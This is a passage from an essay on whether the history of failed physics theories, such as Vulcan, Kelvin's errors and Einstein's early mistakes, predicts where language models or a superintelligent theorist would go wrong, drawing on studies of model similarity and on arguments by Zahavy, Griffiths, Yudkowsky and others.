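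The study is weak evidence about physics. Both the people and the models chose from a fixed list of features, so neither could propose an unconceived alternative, and no theory had consequences that were hard to calculate. The statistical results are correlations, and a theory could be right about causes but disagree with them. The papers dated from 2005 to 2021, so the models' training data probably included many of them. The people spent a median of 2.15 hours on the survey, whereas Kepler worked on the orbit of Mars for years. Li and colleagues describe their study as a single case and say that the format may have favoured the models.

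### How alike the models' ideas are

Pooling helps when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. The scoring system makes it possible to calculate exactly how much it helps. Let $a$ be the average score of $n$ contributors, and let $s$ be the average similarity between two contributors' choices, where 1 means identical choices and 0 means unrelated ones. The pooled score is then

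$$A=\frac{a}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n}+\dfrac{n-1}{n}\,s}}$$

For single features and race, the average similarity was 0.489 between people and 0.757 between models. The formula gives pooled scores of 0.584 for the 73 people and 0.475 for the 25 models, as in the table. Adding an unlimited number of models that were just as accurate and as similar to each other would raise the models' pooled score only to 0.478.

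The models' written theories were more alike than their choices. When Li and colleagues grouped explanations by meaning, between 92 and 100 per cent of the models' explanations fell into a single cluster, depending on the task, compared with between 10 and 32 per cent of people's. The rest of the people's explanations were scattered. The models made large revisions after seeing the results, but all their explanations still fell into one cluster.

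Huygens could correct Descartes, and Perry could correct Kelvin, because each thought differently from the man he corrected. If most theorists were copies of a few similar language models, there might be nobody who thought differently enough to correct their shared errors. This risk comes from the models' similarity to each other, so it would exist even if their errors were nothing like those of human theorists.

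There is already some evidence of narrowing in science, although it concerns people who use AI. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hao and colleagues that AI-assisted research produced three times as many papers, but its topics were 5 per cent less diverse.

One plausible reason the models are similar is that they were trained on similar text, as Li and colleagues suggest. Limited computation doesn't explain the similarity, since people's computation is limited too and their theories were far more varied.

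### Models trained on old text

Researchers can study inherited errors by training a language model only on text written before a discovery, and several such models exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares TypewriterLM, which has seven billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, to other models, including GPT-1900 and Talkie-1930, which are named after their cutoff years. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840.

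*A Language Model from 1913* compares models by how many bits it takes to encode each byte of text, usually one character, using their predictions. For the basic version of TypewriterLM, the figure is 1.235 on text from before the cutoff and 1.604 on later text, an increase of 30 per cent. For GPT-1900 the increase is 40 per cent. Later text is also harder to predict for a modern model, Llama 3.1, which has a cutoff of 2023 and whose figure rises by 42 per cent. These figures don't measure whether a model could discover anything, because new vocabulary and new events make text harder to predict even when it contains no new science.

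A more relevant experiment would give GPT-1900 the measurements of Mercury's orbit and the results of the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Researchers could then ask the model for theories. If it proposed something like relativity, that would show its training on nineteenth-century physics had not stopped it from considering a theory nobody had written down.

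If the model succeeded, it might have learned the answer from later text included by mistake, such as a modern preface in a reprinted book. If it failed, it might have inherited the assumptions of nineteenth-century physicists, or it might be too weak to solve the problem. The largest model in the comparison, Talkie-1930, has only 13 billion parameters. Comparing it with an equally large model trained on later text that excludes relativity could help to separate the two explanations for failure.

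### Whether language models can propose new axioms

Some researchers expect language models to fail even where human theorists succeeded. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues from the example of general relativity that language models can't make the creative step from experience to new axioms. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, divides reasoning into three kinds:

- Induction finds a general rule in many examples.
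- Deduction works out what follows from given premises.
- Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising.

Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit was almost the only evidence to learn from, so a system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would have had little reason to rethink space and time. Deduction needs axioms, and Einstein got his from thought experiments about what falling and acceleration feel like. Zahavy concludes that language models lack the necessary mechanism, and proposes giving AI systems realistic simulations of the physical world.

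Zahavy is more optimistic that AI could do the later stages of Einstein's work. By 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had written down equations very close to the correct ones. They rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity, and finding the mistake took two more years. Zahavy thinks existing AI systems could find errors of this kind by systematically dropping one assumption after another, and that a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity.

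If Zahavy is right, premise 4 is doubtful. Machines would avoid an error that delayed Einstein by two years but fail at the step he got right, so their record would be quite different from that of human physicists.

But the argument doesn't fully support the claim that language models are structurally incapable of abduction. Zahavy grants that an AI system could notice that a constant speed of light is incompatible with Newton's absolute time. Such a contradiction is a reason to look for a new theory, even if both existing theories predict the available data well. The proposed remedy also may not be enough. Zahavy cites Vafa and colleagues as evidence that systems which learn from data miss the underlying laws, but their network learned from simulated physical motion, not text. A defender of the remedy could answer that Einstein imagined changing the situation and asked what an observer would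 notice, which is more than watching things move.

Recent results from AI systems also count against a very pessimistic view, and the best-checked ones are in mathematics. Zahavy mentions AlphaProof, which solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at silver-medal standard in 2024, and GPT-5, one of several systems that reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Another system, Aristotle, produced verified solutions to open research questions. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

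Zahavy classes such proofs as deduction, so they don't refute the claim about axioms. They are more relevant to the argument from boundedness. The axioms already settle most open mathematical questions, which usually stay open because people haven't found the proof, not because they lack data. A machine that finds the proof succeeds where human search failed, even though its own search is also selective. How impressive this is depends on the question, since some stay open mainly because few people have worked on them.

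Without a formal check, an expert has to look for mistakes. Emami and colleagues describe a complexity theorist who used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem. The model planned the paper and expanded the proofs over eight prompts, but the theorist had to supply missing background and correct a false assumption in one lemma.

According to Emami and colleagues, Google's AI system Co-Scientist has also proposed hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs and about antimicrobial resistance, and laboratory experiments confirmed them. Proposing a hypothesis to explain an observation is abduction in Zahavy's sense, although these hypotheses don't replace the foundations of biology. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) goes further and argues that people no longer necessarily make the main creative contribution to a discovery. But Jedlička warns that current systems still make things up and need human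 oversight.

Progress in mathematics may not carry over to physics, because theories of nature take much longer to check. The proof checker Lean can reject a faulty proof almost at once, whereas astronomers took about half a century to rule out the hypothetical planet Vulcan. A machine that proposed theories of gravity as quickly as it proposes proofs would still have to wait for observations that could distinguish them.

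## What past failures can tell us about a superintelligent theorist

According to premise 4, human and machine search are similar enough for the history of human theories to inform what we expect of superintelligent systems. How similar they have to be depends on what we want to predict. A little similarity is enough to predict that a superintelligence will make mistakes, but we need a great deal to predict which ones.

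### Four conclusions of increasing strength

Someone who points to the history of failed theories might draw any of four conclusions about a superintelligent theorist:

- It will sometimes be wrong.
- It will be wrong for the same reasons as human theorists.
- It will be wrong in the same places, and so will miss the theories they missed.
- It will be wrong about as often as they were.

Even if human physicists had never made a mistake, we would know that a superintelligent theorist will sometimes be wrong. For any computable predictor, Putnam's recipe produces a pattern that it fails to predict, and even the ideal reasoner can mispredict until it has enough data.

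We can't conclude that a superintelligent theorist will be wrong for the same reasons as human theorists unless we know what those reasons were. Any reasoner can lack data, and every real reasoner has limited computation, but the size of that limit matters. A machine that did Clairaut's calculation of the Moon's orbit in a minute would have doubted Newton's law for a minute instead of 18 months. Human habits affect a machine only if it learns them from people or its designers build them in.

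A machine would be wrong in the same places only if it had similar data, stated its hypotheses in a similar language, and gave up at gaps of a similar size between one useful theory and the next. The usual meaning of "superintelligence" makes that unlikely for many historical errors. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the word for a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. A system that can beat a whole research field would presumably have corrected Descartes' collision rules, as Huygens did, so only theories that everybody missed could be its blind spots. (The definition doesn't show that anyone can build such a system.)

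How often a theorist is wrong depends on which problems the theorist takes on. A chess player who always meets opponents of equal strength wins about half the decisive games, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. Scientists also choose problems near the limit of what they can do, and a superintelligence might do the same. It could then find every theory we missed and still fail as often as we do, because it would be failing on questions that no human could begin to answer. A similar failure rate would therefore be poor evidence that it searches for theories the way we do.

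### The case that human failures carry over

Some limits apply to every reasoner. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a superintelligence with any amount of computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics. Its main example is chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. The length of a useful forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurements. If errors doubled every two days (an invented rate), measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by about 20 days, and a further thousandfold improvement would add only another 20.

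Other writers have made similar arguments. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* contrasts those who expect a fast leap in intelligence with those who think the complexity of the environment limits prediction, and therefore intelligence.

Extra computation brings poor returns in an exhaustive search for hypotheses, because each doubling adds only one bit to the length of the longest hypothesis within reach. Genewein and colleagues estimate from trends in chip prices, spending on chips and algorithmic efficiency that effective computation grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the maximum length would grow by 3.3 bits a year, or about four characters of text per decade. A machine searching this way would therefore still leave almost every long hypothesis unconsidered, and the true one may be among them.

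*Limits to Learning*, an essay on an online forum, argues that a learner makes fast progress while it can imitate what others already know and slows down when it has nothing left to imitate. On this view, a machine trained on human science might catch up with physicists quickly, but it would then have to make discoveries as slowly as they do.

These arguments establish little more than that a superintelligence would sometimes be wrong. Chaos limits forecasts more than theories, since a meteorologist with exactly the right equations still can't forecast the weather a month ahead. Heninger and Johnson also grant that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that we have missed. Genewein and colleagues list further limits, including the speed of light and the time that experiments take, but they admit that it is hard to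 tell from such limits whether a particular achievement is possible.

### The case that they don't

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky complains that when people hear something is bounded, they assume the bound is of a familiar size. He points out that a supernova's power is also bounded, but protective clothing won't help anyone standing near one.

The figure of 3.3 bits a year also assumes an exhaustive search. Genewein and colleagues say that adding computation to a brute-force search fails in almost every domain except toy problems, and that breakthroughs come from better priors, heuristics and shortcuts. A prior that shortens the description of the right theory by 40 bits speeds up the search as much as a trillion times more computation would. Any prior that makes some theories easier to find makes others harder to find, as a supporter of transfer can point out, so a machine with a better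 prior would still have blind spots. But those blind spots would depend on the machine's own prior, and the history of physics is evidence about the priors of physicists.

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist, explains why human priors and methods might be unusual. He traces much of human intelligence to three limits that machines need not share.

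| Human limit | What people developed in response | Why a machine may not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a million hours of experience | Strong biases for learning from few examples | Developers can often collect more data |
| One brain of fixed capacity | Subgoals and partial solutions that they can reuse | Developers can add processors |
| No way to copy thoughts directly | Language, teaching and institutions such as science | One machine can copy what another has learned |

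The differences in scale are large. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens of text. A person reading that much text aloud at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years.

Rubik's cube shows how such limits affect the kind of solution found, as well as how quickly it is found. Computers have found a shortest solution of at most 20 moves for every position, but the solutions fill a gigantic table and have little structure a person could learn. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. They work through subgoals, such as completing one side first, and the whole method fits in a short booklet. Go experts have similarly found some AI moves alien because the moves served no goal they could recognise.

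If machines don't need subgoals, they may avoid errors from choosing the wrong ones. But they may also miss what people discovered because they had to simplify. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of data has less need to compress it into a theory. The network that predicted planetary positions almost perfectly without learning Newton's law of gravity fits this argument. So a superintelligence could have worse blind spots than ours in some areas, and we couldn't predict them from the history of human failures.

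Griffiths also supplies an argument for the other side. He thinks people make errors because limited computation forces them to use heuristics, and any real machine has limited computation too. This supports the conclusion that limited computation will make machines err, but not that they will use the same heuristics. His examples suggest that they often won't.

A similar disagreement arises about scientific communities. Griffiths compares cultural learning to an algorithm in which each person holds one hypothesis, and each generation learns from the members of the previous one whose hypotheses best explained the data. A hypothesis that nobody in one generation holds can't be passed on to the next. Machines could store every hypothesis that any of them had considered. But a million copies of one system may all propose the same few hypotheses, and Li and colleagues found that language models'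 theories were much more alike than people's.

### How far better reasoning can replace data

Someone who expects a superintelligent theorist to inherit these failures can still say that many human theories failed for lack of data, which faster thinking doesn't supply. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Einstein's Speed*, argues that people often had more relevant data than they used. Mercury's orbit was almost the only observation that counted against Newton's theory of gravity. Yudkowsky believes that Einstein worked from what the known laws of physics had in common and used the orbit only to check his answer.

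Special relativity rests on the idea that nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving. Einstein tried to extend this idea to acceleration. He looked for the simplest theory of gravity that had the properties he expected and conserved energy and momentum. Yudkowsky describes this as ordinary learning from data at a higher level. Einstein had learned what physical laws are like from the laws he knew, so experiments on light and electricity were also evidence about gravity.

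Yudkowsky imagines other Earths on which physicists never had this idea. They explain Mercury's orbit by adding a correction to Newton's law, and they add another when precise clocks on aeroplanes run slightly fast. After decades of this, somebody replaces all the corrections with general relativity. Those physicists would insist that nobody could have found the theory from Mercury's orbit alone, and a historian might attribute the long delay to a lack of data.

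Better reasoning reduces the amount of data that a theorist needs, but only down to a limit. Suppose there are a billion hypotheses, and one reasoner rules out half of those that remain with each observation, while another rules out only a quarter. The first needs about 30 observations to reach a single hypothesis, and the second needs about 72. After 20 observations, both reasoners lack data, but after 50, only the slower one does. Errors made with less data than that limit carry over to any machine.

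Yudkowsky's account of Einstein is too simple. He writes that Einstein completed years of reasoning without a mistake that required further experiments to correct. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by about half the correct amount. Astronomers travelled to eclipses in 1912 and 1914 to measure the bending, but rain stopped one expedition and the outbreak of war stopped another. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that his theory at the time accounted for 18 arcseconds per century of the unexplained rotation of Mercury's orbit, when it needed about 43. Einstein kept the theory anyway, but in November 1915 he named this result as one of his reasons for giving it up. The data helped him find the error, although he also had theoretical reasons and might have found it by thought alone.

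Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to Einstein in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that general relativity went eight years before its first test on new data, at the eclipse of May 1919, and that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the test because Mercury's orbit already supported the theory. But the theory was only three and a half years old at the time of the eclipse. Eight years earlier, in 1911, careful thinkers who trusted Einstein would have trusted a wrong prediction. Their point about Mercury is sound for the finished theory.

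Yudkowsky and Soares regard the demand for new observations as a crutch for a civilisation whose scientists suffer from hindsight bias and sometimes cheat. But a machine with neither fault could still find new observations useful. Anyone who tries enough formulas on known data will find coincidences like Eddington's 137. To guard against them, a machine would have to count every formula it had tried, or test its theories on data it hadn't seen.

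### What nine failures in ten should teach us

Both sides agree that some causes of failure carry over, meaning they would also have misled a superintelligent theorist, and that others don't. The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates how much the proportion matters. Suppose historians list 20 human theories, of which 18 failed, and find one cause for each failure.

Laplace's rule estimates the chance that such a cause will spoil the machine's next theory. After $k$ shared failures among 20 theories, the chance is

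$$s=\frac{k+1}{22}$$

The same rule gives 1/2 before anyone looks at the record. The machine could also fail from causes that don't affect human theorists, which we can't learn about from human history. Suppose these causes ruin 20 per cent of the theories that shared causes leave unharmed. If $s$ is the chance that shared causes make a theory fail, the total chance of failure is $s+0.2\,(1-s)$.

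| What we know | Chance of a shared cause | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the record | 50% | 60% |
| All 18 failures carry over | 86% | 89% |
| Half of them carry over | 45% | 56% |
| None of them carry over | 5% | 24% |

If every cause of human theorists' failures also applies to the machine, the record raises the estimate from 60 to 89 per cent. If half of them apply, the estimate falls slightly, even though nine in ten human theories failed. If none apply, it falls to 24 per cent, because none of the 20 cases then involves a problem that threatens the machine.

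Suppose someone has no idea which of these three cases is true and gives each the same probability. The average of the three estimates is 56 per cent, close to the 60 per cent they started with, so they have learned almost nothing from counting failures without working out their causes.

The example assumes that each failure has only one cause, but Kelvin's error after 1895 had two, stubbornness and a lack of data about the Sun. A historian who attributed it to stubbornness alone would wrongly conclude that a less stubborn machine would have avoided it. The last row of the table is therefore probably too favourable to the machine.

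### Forgotten failures and retold successes

The example also takes the list of 20 theories as given, but every such list depends on what people chose to remember. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky warns that when many scientists work on a puzzle, people remember the one who solved it first, often with the least evidence. This makes reasoning from little evidence look more reliable than it is. He tells readers not to forget the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed.

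One of Yudkowsky's readers asked what percentage of the scientists who tried Einstein's method were right. Nobody knows. If 1,000 theorists each had a 1 per cent chance of guessing a law correctly, about ten would succeed by luck, and a history that described only those ten would make guessing look like an excellent method. Yudkowsky replies that Einstein succeeded several times in a row. With the same invented figures, the chance that any of the 1,000 would guess right three times out of three is only about one in 1,000, so repeated success is good evidence of skill. But Einstein's record shows only that one person could do it, so we still don't know how often people of similar skill failed.

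Retelling a discovery can also remove the failures that came before it. In *The limitations of machine learning in finding the laws of nature*, Derman objects to people who imagine that Newton measured the forces between masses and fitted a formula to them. Newton worked from Kepler's laws, which by Derman's account had taken 40 years and many mistakes to extract. Someone who counts Newton's law as a single quick success leaves out those mistakes.

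People who collect failed theories can overestimate how often theorists fail, because they miss theories that held up without attracting much attention. Suppose 18 of the 20 most discussed theories failed, a rate of 90 per cent, but 80 less discussed theories all held up. The failure rate across all 100 is then 18 per cent. But if we also count 900 ideas that the same theorists tried and crossed out in their notebooks, 918 of 1,000 failed. We have to decide what counts as a theory before we can say which of these rates a superintelligence should match.

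### Proposing a wrong theory and keeping it

For anyone who relies on a superintelligence's conclusions, how often it keeps a wrong theory, and for how long, matters more than how many wrong ideas it considers. Wrong ideas do little harm if they are discarded. Kepler tried other curves for Mars before he adopted the ellipse, and those attempts helped him find it. If every wrong proposal counted as a failure, a superintelligence that considered a million hypotheses and kept the best would have a far worse record than any human, because nearly all of its proposals would be wrong.

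Keeping a theory after it fails a test isn't always a mistake. In 1906 the German physicist Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that disagreed with special relativity. Einstein kept his theory, and later experiments supported him. In 1913 he also kept the theory that gave the wrong figure for Mercury, but that theory was wrong. A good reasoner weighs the chance that the measurement is wrong against the chance that the theory is, and will sometimes misjudge which to trust. So even a machine with no pride or loyalty might keep a false theory after a failed test. It should lose confidence in that theory as failures accumulate, which Le Verrier never did with Vulcan.

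A faster thinker can give up a theory sooner only if evidence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast.

They expect an intelligent reasoner to shorten the rest of the process too. It could run many cheap tests at once, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or build something that works whichever theory is true. The makers of the first GPS satellites took the last approach when they provided for clocks both with and without Einstein's corrections. Such a design lets a theorist be wrong without serious consequences, but it gives no protection against an unconceived alternative, because the theorist must have thought of the right theory to allow for it.

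### Where the record is most informative

The human record is the best guide to a superintelligent theorist when a theory failed for lack of data, because an ideal reasoner would have lacked the same data. Hirahara and Nanashima's lower limit on the data needed applies to every learner, however much computation it has. We can draw conclusions about a machine from failures due to limited search only if we know how far the machine can search, and from failures due to habit only if we know where its habits came from.

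Genewein and colleagues note that the ideal reasoner's guarantee applies to its average performance over all computable environments, and that a more specialised system may do better on a particular set of tasks. A machine could therefore be right where the ideal would be wrong, if its bias happened to suit the problem. But if two theories fit the data equally well, the machine can't learn from those data that its bias is the right one.

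Griffiths names particle physics and cosmology as sciences in which data are so limited that machines may have to learn more like people do. Cosmologists, for example, test theories against how the temperature of the oldest light in the universe varies across the sky. Five numbers describe the broadest pattern they use. The theories predict only the average of the squares of such numbers, and five samples leave an uncertainty of about 63 per cent in that average. A better telescope or a cleverer analyst could not reduce this uncertainty, because we have only one sky to observe.

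We can't predict from past failures which theories a superintelligence would get wrong for this reason. It would start with the data that settled the old disputes, so it would have no reason to propose the planet Vulcan. It would make its errors on subjects where data are scarce now, such as the earliest moments of the universe.

Even when the evidence favors a false theory, a superintelligent theorist needn't be as confident in it as people were. Le Verrier's evidence in 1859 made unseen matter near Mercury likely but not certain, and a machine with the same observations could have assigned it a probability that reflected this uncertainty.
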